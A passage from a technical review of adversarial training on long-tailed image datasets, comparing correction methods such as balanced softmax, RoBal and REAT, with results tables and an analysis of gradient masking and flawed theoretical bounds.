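- Class-aware temperature multiplies each score by $(n_i/n_{\max})^{0.3}$, a factor of 1 for aeroplanes and 0.31 for trucks.

Fine-tuning retrains only the final layer of the trained network, using resampling or reweighting. One epoch raised clean accuracy, and more made little difference. Corrections at prediction time, such as subtracting $\log n_i$ from the scores or dividing each weight vector by a power of $n_i$, need no training.

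### Clean accuracy recovers, robust accuracy barely moves

The study used WideResNet-34-10, a five-step attack during training and the checkpoint from the last epoch. Methods that changed the training loss changed only the outer loss. Wu and colleagues searched for the best settings of each method, which may flatter the results slightly. These are the main ones, in per cent:

| Method | Where it enters | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
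|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | – | 62.33 | 29.30 | 28.15 |
| Resampling | Sampling | 58.62 | 25.06 | 24.25 |
| Reweighting, with focal loss | Outer loss | 64.33 | 34.53 | 29.01 |
| Class-aware margin | Outer loss | 63.24 | 29.81 | 28.70 |
| Class-aware bias | Outer loss | 74.46 | 32.45 | 30.55 |
| Final layer retrained with resampling | Fine-tuning | 70.88 | 29.81 | 28.59 |
| Class-aware bias | Prediction | 74.25 | 31.95 | 30.45 |
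| Classifier rescaling | Prediction | 73.84 | 39.05 | 28.23 |

Nine of the 15 variants raised clean accuracy by more than seven points, but none raised accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 2.4 points. The class-aware bias did best on both measures and worked almost equally well whether applied during training or at prediction time. Resampling throughout training was worse than no correction, although the same resampling improved clean accuracy when only the final layer was retrained.

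The class-aware bias raised the network's accuracy on clean images by 12.1 points, but boundary error also grew by 9.7 points, so about four fifths of the gain disappeared under attack.

The two-class model from the previous section predicts a much better result. In its worked example, removing the adversarially trained classifier's bias raises average accuracy over the two classes by 12 points on clean data and 11 points under attack. These figures are only a rough guide because the example's parameters are arbitrary, but the contrast suggests that a shifted decision boundary is not the main obstacle to robustness in real networks. The shortage of data, which the model leaves out, probably matters more. Once the boundary moves, 100 images may be enough for a network to recognise trucks, but too few for it to do so under attack.

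A later experiment supports this explanation. Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 at the same imbalance ratio and averaged three runs. Balanced softmax raised clean accuracy from 51.3% to 67.0% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.7% to 31.2%. Training on a balanced set with the same total number of images gave 73.0% and 37.8%. Balanced softmax closed 72% of the gap in clean accuracy but only 34% of the gap in robust accuracy. Cho and colleagues also report that balanced softmax helped tail classes but left them less robust than plain adversarial training on balanced data did.

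The other losses that Li and colleagues tried made little difference. Reweighting by effective number reached 28.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and the class-aware margin reached 28.0%, both within 0.6 points of plain adversarial training. When they added balanced softmax to TRADES and MART, the networks failed to converge, perhaps because its gradient conflicted with the gradient of the penalty on differences between clean and attacked predictions.

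Small differences in Wu and colleagues' table also deserve caution. In a supplementary experiment, they repeated plain adversarial training with 128 images per batch instead of 64, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 28.15% to 26.78%, a larger change than the gain from most of the corrections.

### Inner loss and outer loss

The supplementary experiment compared changing the inner loss, the outer loss or both. With plain cross-entropy in both, clean accuracy was 62.29% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 26.78%.

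| Correction | Inner loss only | Outer loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-aware margin | 61.27 / 28.23 | 60.70 / 26.75 | 60.79 / 26.97 |
| Reweighting | 66.77 / 21.07 | 62.76 / 27.77 | 62.78 / 27.94 |
| Class-aware temperature | 63.98 / 25.96 | 72.93 / 29.45 | 72.70 / 27.21 |
| Class-aware bias | 64.09 / 27.31 | 71.33 / 27.82 | 73.00 / 28.28 |

The class-aware bias raised clean accuracy by 9.0 points in the outer loss but by only 1.8 in the inner loss, and the class-aware temperature showed a similar difference. Correcting the outer loss helps more because that loss trains the network to match the labels, and 36% of the labels are aeroplanes. The inner loss only determines how each image's pixels are altered. Whatever the alterations, the network still trains on 50 aeroplanes for every truck, and an uncorrected outer loss still trains it to favour aeroplanes.

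Class weights in the inner loss cannot alter the attack, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value. Multiplying an image's loss by a positive weight scales its whole gradient but leaves every sign unchanged. Consistent with this, when Li and colleagues added three kinds of class weight to the inner loss while using balanced softmax in the outer loss, accuracy under AutoAttack changed by between −0.1 and +0.4 points, within the variation between runs.

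Reweighting the inner loss lowered robust accuracy by 5.7 points in Wu and colleagues' experiment and raised clean accuracy. The class weights can't explain this, but in the main study they had combined reweighting with focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. If they did the same here, their form of focal loss, which scores every class separately, probably weakened the training attack. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they weakened the attack directly. Cutting it from five steps to one raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 64.9% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 28.1% to 25.4%.

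The class-aware margin is the one correction that seemed to work best in the inner loss, with a gain of 1.5 points under AutoAttack. But the network trained this way had about the same accuracy under AutoAttack (28.23%) as under PGD (28.22%). This is unusual because AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so the gain needs replication.

The ranking of the outer-loss corrections is also unstable. It changed with batch size, although Wu and colleagues say that batch size does not affect the relative comparison. With 128 images per batch, the class-aware temperature beat the class-aware bias by 1.6 points both on clean images and under AutoAttack. With 64, the bias was ahead by 1.4 points on clean images and 1.9 under AutoAttack.

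The inner step, the search for adversarial examples, may still matter in other ways. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* suggests that it can amplify the bias towards head classes. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) adjusts the perturbation size for each class, which changes the attacked image, unlike a class weight.

### False gains from rescaled scores

Classifier rescaling has the highest robust accuracy under PGD in the main study. It raises accuracy from 29.3% to 39.1% under PGD, but by only 0.08 points under AutoAttack. The method divides each class's weight vector by $n_i^{0.3}$, which is 12.9 for aeroplanes and 4.0 for trucks. This shrinks aeroplane scores more than truck scores, which moves the decision boundary and explains the higher clean accuracy. It also makes every score smaller, which weakens PGD.

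The reason lies in the gradient of cross-entropy. With respect to the image's features, Wu and colleagues write it as

$$\nabla_{f(x)}\mathcal{L}_{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(W_i - W_y).$$

Each term pushes the features away from the true class $y$ and towards another class $i$, weighted by the predicted probability $p_i$. The attack therefore concentrates on the wrong classes with the highest predicted probabilities, which is usually efficient.

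Take a photograph of a truck with scores of 3 for truck, 2 for car and 0 for aeroplane. Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number never changes the prediction, but it changes the probabilities a great deal:

| Scores multiplied by | Truck | Car | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about $10^{-13}$ |
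| 100 | 1 | about $4\times10^{-44}$ | about $10^{-130}$ |

At the original scale, the push towards car is about seven times as strong as the push towards aeroplane, because car is the closer rival. At ten times the scale, the gradient is tiny, but PGD still works because it uses only the signs. At a hundred times the scale, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. This is the vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein described. It affects only images that the network classifies correctly, because the true class's probability approaches 1 only for those images. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the share of zeros in the gradient therefore levelled off near the clean accuracy rather than at 100%.

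Compressed scores cause a different failure. At a hundredth of the scale, the push towards aeroplane is almost as strong as the push towards car, although aeroplane is a much harder target. As the scores shrink further, every probability approaches $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, and the gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_i W_i - W_y = \overline{W} - W_y .$$

This direction points from the true class to the average of all classes. It is the same for every truck and at every attack step, so the attack ignores which class a particular truck most resembles, and that information is what makes it efficient. Wu and colleagues conclude that the iterative attack reduces to a single step. This is slightly too strong, because the direction is fixed only in feature space and can correspond to different pixel changes at each step.

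An experiment confirmed that scale alone could produce a false gain in robustness. Multiplying the final layer of one trained network by a range of constants did not change its clean accuracy or its accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under PGD was lowest near the original scale and rose when the layer was scaled up or down.

AutoAttack avoids the problem partly through its second loss, the scale-invariant ratio of Croce and Hein. When the network classifies an image correctly and its three highest scores are $s_1 > s_2 > s_3$, this loss is

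$$-\frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

For the truck photograph, it is $-(3-2)/(3-0) = -1/3$ at every scale in the table.

A large gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results is therefore a warning sign. The gap was 1.2 points for plain adversarial training, but 10.8 for rescaling and 6.8 for a related method that divides each weight vector by the square of its length. Reweighting had a gap of 5.5 points, and focal loss may be partly responsible, since it rewards confident predictions less. When Li and colleagues used focal loss without class weights, accuracy rose by 1.3 points under PGD but fell by 0.7 under AutoAttack. Balanced softmax also gained more under PGD than under AutoAttack in their tests, by 5.7 points compared with 3.4.

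RoBal, which Wu and colleagues developed from this study, has the same weakness. When Li and colleagues multiplied its scores by ten while computing the attack, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 38.5% to 33.5%. They attribute the original 38.5% to vanishing gradients. Scores that were too small seem a likelier cause than scores that were too large, since enlarging the scores made the attack stronger.

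The problem also affects text models and attacks that don't use gradients. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model was 20.4% accurate against one attack that replaces words and measures how the predicted probabilities change. After they enlarged the scores to make the model extremely confident, its accuracy under this attack rose to 59.3%, while its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 89.0%. Most of this apparent robustness disappeared when they rescaled the scores before attacking.

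### Reweighting and separability

These averages don't measure how much accuracy a correction takes from the common classes. Giving rare classes more weight in the outer loss lowers accuracy on common ones, and this tradeoff is strong in adversarial training. Separable Reweighted Adversarial Training (SRAT), a method from July 2021, addresses it. According to the theory behind SRAT, one key reason for the tradeoff is poor separability, meaning that the classes lie too close together relative to their spread.

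The two-class model from the previous section shows how this works. Let $m$ again be the distance from zero to each class's mean score, and let $r$ be the number of common examples for every rare one. If each rare example counts $w$ times in the loss, the classifier behaves as if the ratio were $r/w$, and the best bias towards the common class becomes

$$b^* = \frac{\ln (r/w)}{2m} = \frac{\ln r}{2m} - \frac{\ln w}{2m}.$$

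The weight moves the decision boundary by $\ln w/(2m)$. An attack makes $m$ smaller, so the same weight moves the boundary further. The boundary also moves through a region with more examples of the common class, because the two classes overlap more.

In the earlier example, $r=5$, and $m$ is 1.41 without an attack and 0.71 with one. The table compares ordinary training, tested on clean examples, with adversarial training, tested on attacked ones:

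| Weight of a rare example | Ordinary: common-class error | Ordinary: rare-class error | Adversarial: common-class error | Adversarial: rare-class error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Equalising the two classes requires a weight of 5 in both ordinary and adversarial training. This weight adds about 6 points to the common class's error in ordinary training and about 21 in adversarial training. A poorly chosen weight also does more damage in adversarial training, where going from 5 to 10 adds another 17 points to the common class's error, compared with 4 in ordinary training.

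The rare class also gains more under adversarial training, so the greater harm doesn't by itself make reweighting a bad choice. At a weight of 5, the average error over the two classes falls in both cases. But under attack, no weight can bring both errors below 0.24 unless $m$ is larger.

SRAT therefore combines reweighting with an attempt to learn features that separate the classes better. In the model, raising $m$ from 0.71 to 1.41 would cut the error of both classes from 0.24 to 0.08 at equal weighting and make the choice of weight less critical. Separability cannot be set directly in a real network, because the attacker can still change every pixel and the rare classes still have few images to learn better features from.

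Independent evidence for the idea is modest. In their main study, Wu and colleagues tested a cosine classifier, which scores a class by the angle between its weight vector and the image's features, ignoring their lengths. They then added a margin, which pushes classes apart by requiring the true class's score to exceed the others by a fixed amount. The margin raised clean accuracy from 56.6% to 58.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.2% to 28.5%. Both AutoAttack figures are close to that of plain adversarial training. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) reported that a stronger penalty for small angles between classes improved tail robustness on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100.

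### Perturbations as data augmentation

In *Comparative Study of Adversarial Training Methods for Long-tailed Classification*, presented at a workshop in October 2021, Li, Ma and colleagues studied whether perturbing training images could raise clean accuracy on long-tailed data. They used the term "adversarial training" for this form of data augmentation, which included random noise as well as changes computed from gradients. They did not measure accuracy under attack.

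On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10, an ordinary ResNet-32 was 84.9% accurate. The best result, 86.1%, came from combining random noise matched to the dataset's statistics with a penalty on changes in the predictions. This raised accuracy on the five rarest classes from 81.7% to 84.2% and left accuracy on the five most common almost unchanged. A gradient-based method called BLT reached 85.6%, with most of its gain in the common classes.

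RoBal, the only method in the comparison designed to resist attacks, came last at 72.3%. Adversarial training usually trades some clean accuracy for robustness, so this result is weak evidence about RoBal's value as a defence. Compared with the ordinary network, RoBal lost 21.6 points on the five most common classes and 3.7 on the five rarest.

This looks like the tension that SRAT addresses, but class difficulty probably explains part of it. Li, Ma and colleagues report per-class results for a version of RoBal that also trained on unperturbed images. Its accuracy on aeroplanes and cars, the two most common classes, was only about three points below the ordinary network's. It lost 14 points on birds, 14 on deer and 7 on cats, the three classes that Wu and colleagues had found least robust even with balanced data. On trucks, the rarest class, it was 5.8 points more accurate than the ordinary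 network.

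## RoBal and REAT, the first methods built for the problem, 2021 to 2023

After testing existing corrections one at a time, Wu and colleagues combined several of them into a method called RoBal, short for "robust and balanced". It changes the network's final layer, the training loss and the rule that turns scores into predictions. Two years later, Li and colleagues proposed Re-balancing Adversarial Training (REAT), which keeps the ordinary final layer and tries to change the adversarial examples used in training. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, both methods beat plain adversarial training by about four points under AutoAttack. Balanced softmax, which both methods include, produces most of that gain on its own.

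### Vector lengths and the cosine classifier

An ordinary final layer computes the score of class $i$ as

$$W_i^T f(x) + b_i = \|W_i\|\,\|f(x)\|\cos\theta_i + b_i .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the class's weight vector $W_i$ and the image's features $f(x)$, and $b_i$ is a fixed bias. Wu and colleagues argue that the lengths of both vectors cause problems. The weight vectors of rare classes tend to be shorter, which lowers those classes' scores.

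An attacker can also change the prediction by changing the length of the feature vector. Suppose a photograph of a truck has raw scores of 9 for aeroplane and 6 for truck. With 5,000 aeroplanes and 100 trucks in the training set, logit adjustment at prediction time adds 3.91 to the truck score relative to the aeroplane score, so the truck score is higher by 0.91. If an attack makes the feature vector 40% longer without turning it, the raw scores become 12.6 and 8.4. The difference of 4.2 is larger than the 3.91 adjustment, so the network predicts aeroplane.

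Wu and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the feature vector's length before and after an attack. The length tended to increase more for images on which the attack succeeded. This correlation fits the argument but doesn't prove that the extra length caused the mistakes. In a layer without bias terms, extra length alone can't change the prediction, because it multiplies every class's score by the same number. The weakness therefore matters most for networks that add a bias to correct for class frequency.

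RoBal uses a cosine classifier, which divides the feature vector and each class's weight vector by their lengths. It scores class $i$ by $s\cos\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors and $s=10$. An attacker can then change the prediction only by changing the direction of the feature vector. In practice, Wu and colleagues add a small constant to the length of the weight vector before dividing, because this worked slightly better.

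The RoBal paper justifies its cosine classifier partly by boundary error, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly until they are attacked. In the paper's study of existing methods, this was 29.4% for a cosine classifier and 34.2% for an ordinary layer. Much of the difference arises because the cosine classifier had lower clean accuracy, and so fewer correct answers to lose. AutoAttack overturned 52% of its correct answers and 55% of the ordinary layer's, so its advantage by that measure was small.

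### A margin for every pair of classes

RoBal's training loss starts from balanced softmax, with a setting $\tau_b$ that controls the strength of the correction. For a training image of class $y$, balanced softmax effectively requires the score of $y$ to exceed that of a rival class $i$ by $\tau_b\log(n_i/n_y)$. This margin is negative when $y$ is the larger class, so an aeroplane image can score higher for truck, a rarer class, than for aeroplane and still have a low loss. Wu and colleagues expect this to make the features of the common classes less distinctive.

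They compensate with a second margin that grows with the size of the true class:

$$m_y = \frac{\tau_m}{s}\log\frac{n_y}{n_{\min}} + m_0 .$$

The constant $m_0$ is the same for all classes, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest class. With both corrections, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} \exp\big[-s\,(\cos\theta_y-\cos\theta_i-m_{yi})\big]\Big),$$

$$m_{yi} = m_0 + \frac{1}{s}\Big[\tau_b\log(n_i/n_y) + \tau_m\log(n_y/n_{\min})\Big].$$

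The term for rival $i$ becomes small only when the cosine of the true class exceeds the rival's by clearly more than $m_{yi}$. Rearranging the margin gives

$$m_{yi} = m_0 + \frac{1}{s}\Big[\tau_b\log n_i - (\tau_b-\tau_m)\log n_y - \tau_m\log n_{\min}\Big],$$

in which the size of the true class appears only once. As long as $\tau_b$ is larger than $\tau_m$, smaller classes still get larger margins.

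For CIFAR-10-LT, Yue and colleagues list RoBal's settings as $s=10$, $\tau_b=1.5$, $\tau_m=0.3$ and $m_0=0.1$. For a truck image with aeroplane as the rival, the margin is

$$m_{yi} = 0.15\times\log 50 + 0.03\times\log 1 + 0.1 = 0.587 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.687 .$$

For an aeroplane image with truck as the rival, it is $-0.587 + 0.117 + 0.1 = -0.369$. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| True class | Rival class | Margin without the $\tau_m$ term | Full margin |
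|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Aeroplane | 0.687 | 0.687 |
| Truck | Car | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Truck | Ship | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Aeroplane | Car | 0.035 | 0.152 |
| Aeroplane | Truck | −0.487 | −0.369 |

Cosines range only from −1 to 1, so a margin of 0.687 is a strict requirement. The added term leaves the truck margins unchanged because trucks are the smallest class. It raises every aeroplane margin by 0.117, but the aeroplane's margin over truck is still negative, so the term only partly solves the problem it was meant to address.

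### Prediction-time correction and consistency penalty

Equal vector lengths don't make a network impartial, because training can still turn the features towards the common classes. When Wu and colleagues used only the uniform margin $m_0$, accuracy still fell clearly on the rare classes. RoBal can therefore also correct the scores at prediction time:

$$\arg\max_i\;\Big[s\cos\theta_i - \tau_p\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\Big].$$

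This is logit adjustment applied to cosines. With $\tau_p=1.5$, the model predicts truck over aeroplane unless truck's cosine is more than 0.59 lower. The training margins and this correction have much the same effect. Wu and colleagues got good results either with $\tau_b-\tau_m=1.2$ in training or with $\tau_b=\tau_m$ and $\tau_p=1.5$ at prediction.

The last part is a penalty in the style of TRADES, which gives the complete loss

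$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1(x+\delta,y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\cos\theta(x+\delta),\,\cos\theta(x)\big),$$

where $\cos\theta(x)$ stands for the cosines of all the classes. The weight $\alpha$ is 6 on CIFAR-10-LT and 3 on CIFAR-100-LT. TRADES computes its classification loss on clean images, whereas RoBal uses attacked ones. The attack itself makes no allowance for class frequency: it maximises ordinary cross-entropy on the cosines, without the margins.

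### RoBal's results

Wu and colleagues tested two versions of RoBal on WideResNet-34-10, with RoBal-N tuned towards clean accuracy and RoBal-R towards robustness. Hypersphere embedding, one of the methods they compared, also uses a cosine classifier with a uniform margin but doesn't correct for class frequency. The imbalance ratio was 50 for CIFAR-10-LT and 10 for CIFAR-100-LT. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-20 and AutoAttack, in per cent.

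| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.33 / 29.30 / 28.15 | 48.96 / 17.26 / 16.26 |
| TRADES | 54.29 / 30.20 / 28.94 | 43.71 / 21.13 / 18.68 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 58.47 / 31.73 / 28.45 | 48.63 / 19.56 / 17.60 |
| RoBal-N | 75.52 / 33.50 / 31.72 | 51.63 / 19.01 / 18.16 |
| RoBal-R | 74.51 / 33.87 / 32.04 | 50.38 / 19.48 / 18.69 |

On CIFAR-10-LT, RoBal-R beat plain adversarial training by 12.2 points in clean accuracy and 3.9 points under AutoAttack, but none of the rival methods in this comparison corrects for class frequency. The same paper also tested balanced softmax, which does correct for it, on an ordinary final layer. RoBal-R beat that version by 1.5 points under AutoAttack and by almost nothing in clean accuracy.

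RoBal's results were weaker on CIFAR-100-LT. RoBal-R matched TRADES under AutoAttack but was less accurate under PGD, although its clean accuracy was 6.7 points higher. Wu and colleagues suggest that the lower imbalance ratio or the larger number of classes may explain the smaller improvement.

They also varied the imbalance ratio on CIFAR-10-LT. Under AutoAttack, RoBal's lead over plain adversarial training was 3.4 points at a ratio of 10, 5.6 at 20, 4.6 at 50 and 3.0 at 100, so the gain did not grow steadily with the imbalance. At a ratio of 50, RoBal reached 32.70% in this experiment, more than either version reached in the main comparison, so a difference of a few tenths between methods means little.

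### Which margins matter

Wu and colleagues varied the margins in a separate experiment at a ratio of 50. "Prediction correction" in this table means a nonzero $\tau_p$.

| Setting | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No margins, no prediction correction | 63.51 | 28.47 |
| $m_0=0.1$ only | 63.17 | 29.13 |
| Prediction correction only | 75.98 | 30.46 |
| $m_0=0.1$ and prediction correction | 75.51 | 31.24 |
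| $m_0=0.2$ and prediction correction | 74.83 | 32.04 |
| $m_0=0.3$ and prediction correction | 71.31 | 31.28 |
| $m_0=0.1$, $\tau_b-\tau_m=1.2$, $\tau_m=0$ | 75.08 | 31.79 |
| $m_0=0.1$, $\tau_b-\tau_m=1.2$, $\tau_m=0.3$ | 74.51 | 32.04 |
| $m_0=0.1$, $\tau_b-\tau_m=1.2$, $\tau_m=0.6$ | 71.84 | 31.41 |

Correcting for class frequency at prediction time raised clean accuracy by about 12 points, much more than it raised robust accuracy. A moderate uniform margin then raised accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 1.6 points. The extra margin for common classes reduced the boundary error, as Wu and colleagues intended, from 43.3 points at $\tau_m=0$ to 42.5 at $\tau_m=0.3$ and 40.4 at $\tau_m=0.6$. But accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only a quarter of a point before falling, and clean accuracy fell as $\tau_m$ increased.

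RoBal reached 32.04% robust accuracy with all of its class-dependent training margins, and the same figure with only a uniform margin of 0.2 and the correction at prediction time. The simpler setting also had slightly higher clean accuracy. This suggests that RoBal does not need its elaborate pairwise margins. The experiment did not remove the cosine classifier or the consistency penalty, so it cannot show whether they are needed.

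### A preliminary test on ImageNet-LT

ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes and much larger images than CIFAR, so multi-step adversarial training takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50 with two single-step procedures, which need less compute, and used smaller perturbation budgets. With the better procedure and a budget of 4/255, adding RoBal raised clean accuracy from 21.9% to 25.9% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 9.5% to 11.9%. At 2/255, clean accuracy rose from 25.6% to 30.0% and PGD accuracy from 14.6% to 17.7%.

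RoBal did better on both measures in all four comparisons. None of them included AutoAttack, and PGD can overstate the robustness of a cosine classifier, so the gain in clean accuracy is better established than the gain in robustness.

### REAT and the bias in training attacks

Li and colleagues began by recording which class a ResNet-18 assigned to each adversarial example during training. On balanced CIFAR-10, the assigned classes were spread evenly, but on CIFAR-10-LT the network assigned most of the examples to the head classes. PGD tends to push an image towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, which in a biased network is usually a common class. The network therefore seldom trains on adversarial examples that it mistakes for a rare class, such as a car it mistakes for a truck.

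Li and colleagues conclude that attacks during training should spread the network's wrong predictions more evenly over the classes. This may not be right. If aeroplane is the easiest wrong answer for a photograph of a truck, an attacker will aim for it at test time too, so the network needs to be trained against that attack. The uneven spread could also come from the network's bias, in which case correcting the outer loss should reduce it without changing the attack.

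They also plotted the features of attacked images with t-SNE and found that rare classes occupied less space than common ones. This is only a rough indication, because areas in a t-SNE plot do not reliably measure the space that classes occupy in the network's feature space.

### The bound on robust risk

REAT's theoretical support is a lower bound on the robust risk, the expected rate of mistakes under the worst perturbation within the budget. Let $F(x)$ be the predicted class, $x_i^j$ the $j$-th image of class $i$, and $g(x)$ a perturbed version of $x$ that changes the prediction if one exists within the budget. Li and colleagues assume that larger classes have lower risk and derive

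$$R_{\text{rob}} \ge \sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{1}{C}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\mathbb{1}\{F(x_i^j)\neq i\} + \sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\mathbb{1}\{F(g(x_i^j))\neq F(x_i^j)\}\Big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first inner sum counts mistakes on clean images, and Li and colleagues associate these mistakes with entangled features. The second counts images whose prediction an attack can change, and they associate these changes with the classes assigned to adversarial examples.

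The bound is wrong as printed because its right-hand side adds up numbers of images rather than proportions. If a model misclassified 1,400 of 14,000 clean images in ten classes, the bound would put the risk at 140 or more, although risk cannot exceed 1.

Using proportions would not fix the proof, because the inequality is also reversed. The proof replaces each class's share of the training data with an equal share, which increases the total error when rare classes have higher error. For example, if there are five common examples for every rare one, and the error rate is 10% on common examples and 60% on rare ones, the total error is about 18% in the training mix and 35% with equal shares. The equal-share error therefore cannot be a lower bound on the training-mix error.

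A simpler upper bound does hold. If an attack can get an image misclassified, either the model already misclassifies it or the attack can change the model's prediction, so robust error is at most the sum of the rates of these two cases. The bound is a reason to reduce both rates, but it does not depend on which wrong class an attacked image ends up in, so the theory does not support balancing those classes.

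### Effective numbers in the inner step

To rebalance the attack, REAT borrows the effective number of samples, which Cui and colleagues introduced to account for overlap between training images. Li and colleagues treat adversarial examples as new samples drawn near the clean ones. After each epoch, they count the adversarial examples that the network assigned to class $i$ and call the result $n_i$. With $N_i$ clean training images in the class, the weight for the next epoch is

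$$w_i = \frac{C}{E_{n_i}\sum_j 1/E_{n_j}}, \qquad E_{n_i} = \frac{1-\beta_i^{\,n_i}}{1-\beta_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{N_i-1}{N_i}.$$

The inner step then maximises the re-balancing loss, which is cross-entropy multiplied by the weight:

$$\mathrm{RBL} = -w_i\log\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

In the first epoch, $N_i$ replaces $n_i$. This makes $E_{n_i}$ about 63% of $N_i$ for every class, so the weights start almost exactly inversely proportional to class size, and a truck has 50 times the weight of an aeroplane. If the network later assigns 6,000 adversarial examples to aeroplane and 50 to truck, the effective numbers become about 3,494 and 39.5, and a truck has 88 times the weight.

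As written, however, this weight cannot change the attack, and neither can other class weights, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, as Croce and Hein note for this type of perturbation. The weight is also that of the image's true class, so even an attack that used the full gradient would take longer or shorter steps in the same direction and would not aim at a different wrong class.

Li and colleagues nevertheless report that RBL, when combined with long-tailed recognition losses, increased fivefold the number of adversarial examples assigned to tail classes. The losses may explain the increase, because they act in the outer step and make the network itself less biased. Alternatively, the code used in the experiments may differ from the formula.

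### The feature penalty

REAT's other part, called TAIL, changes the outer loss and tries to give rare classes more room in the feature space. It first applies softmax to each image's feature vector to get a set of positive numbers $f^p$ that add up to 1. It then compares each tail-class image $i$ with every image $j$ in a batch of $B$:

$$R_i = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}(-1)^{\mathbb{1}(y_i=y_j)}\,(\omega_{y_i}+\omega_{y_j})\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_j^p\,\|\,f_i^p\big), \qquad \omega_c=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k N_k}{N_c}} .$$

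The term is negative for two images of different classes, so training lowers the loss by moving their features apart. It is positive for two images of the same class, so training draws their features together. The penalty is the average of $R_i$ over the tail images in the batch, and REAT adds it to balanced softmax or another long-tailed loss.

Li and colleagues count roughly the last third of the classes as the tail, which in CIFAR-10-LT means frogs, horses, ships and trucks. At a ratio of 50, $\omega$ is 11.8 for trucks, 9.5 for ships and 1.7 for aeroplanes. A truck and a ship have a combined weight of 21.4, compared with 13.5 for a truck and an aeroplane. The penalty therefore separates rare classes from each other most strongly, although aeroplanes and cars are the classes that most outnumber trucks.

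It also operates on few images. A batch of 128 contains, on average, about eight tail images and fewer than one truck image. Roughly three quarters of batches have no pair of truck images to draw together.

### REAT's results

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a ten-step training attack and three runs per setting. The table compares RoBal and REAT with balanced softmax alone on CIFAR-10-LT. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column shows plain adversarial training on a balanced set with the same total number of images, which Li and colleagues regard as an experimental upper bound.

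| Imbalance ratio | Balanced softmax | RoBal | REAT | Balanced set, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.27 / 38.81 | 75.33 / 39.30 | 75.20 / 39.25 | 77.12 / 41.50 |
| 20 | 72.31 / 36.18 | 71.92 / 36.17 | 72.73 / 36.53 | 75.61 / 40.01 |
| 50 | 66.99 / 31.15 | 66.08 / 31.14 | 67.33 / 32.08 | 72.98 / 37.75 |
| 100 | 62.70 / 28.60 | 60.11 / 28.64 | 63.92 / 28.90 | 72.83 / 37.24 |

REAT was more robust than balanced softmax at every imbalance ratio, but by less than a point. At a ratio of 100, it closed only 3% of the gap to the balanced set. Its lead over RoBal came mostly from clean accuracy, especially at high ratios.

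The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100-LT. RoBal was slightly more robust at imbalance ratios of 10 and 20, and REAT at 50. REAT's clean accuracy was 2.4 to 3.2 points higher than RoBal's, but balanced softmax alone matched or exceeded it. When Yue and colleagues later retrained RoBal and REAT under nearly the same settings, both were about as robust as balanced softmax.

REAT did better on a long-tailed version of Tiny ImageNet, where class sizes fell linearly from 500 images to five. With a budget of 2/255, it raised clean accuracy from 40.3% to 43.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.7% to 30.7%. The baseline appears to be plain adversarial training, so some of this improvement probably comes from REAT's long-tailed loss. The comparison excluded RoBal because its settings for the dataset were not available.

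Li and colleagues also tested the parts of REAT separately at a ratio of 50. The figures in brackets are standard errors:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax | 66.99 (0.17) | 31.15 (0.49) |
| With RBL | 67.46 (0.65) | 31.68 (0.33) |
| With RBL and TAIL | 67.33 (0.45) | 32.08 (0.12) |

The full gain of 0.93 points is just under two standard errors of the difference, too little to show with three runs that the improvement is real. TAIL might produce all of it, because RBL, as written, should have no effect, but the table has no version with TAIL but without RBL to test this.

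The choice of outer loss mattered much more than either of REAT's two additions. When Li and colleagues replaced balanced softmax with focal loss, effective-number weighting or the class-aware margin, REAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to between 27.2% and 28.7%. With each of these losses, the two additions together raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

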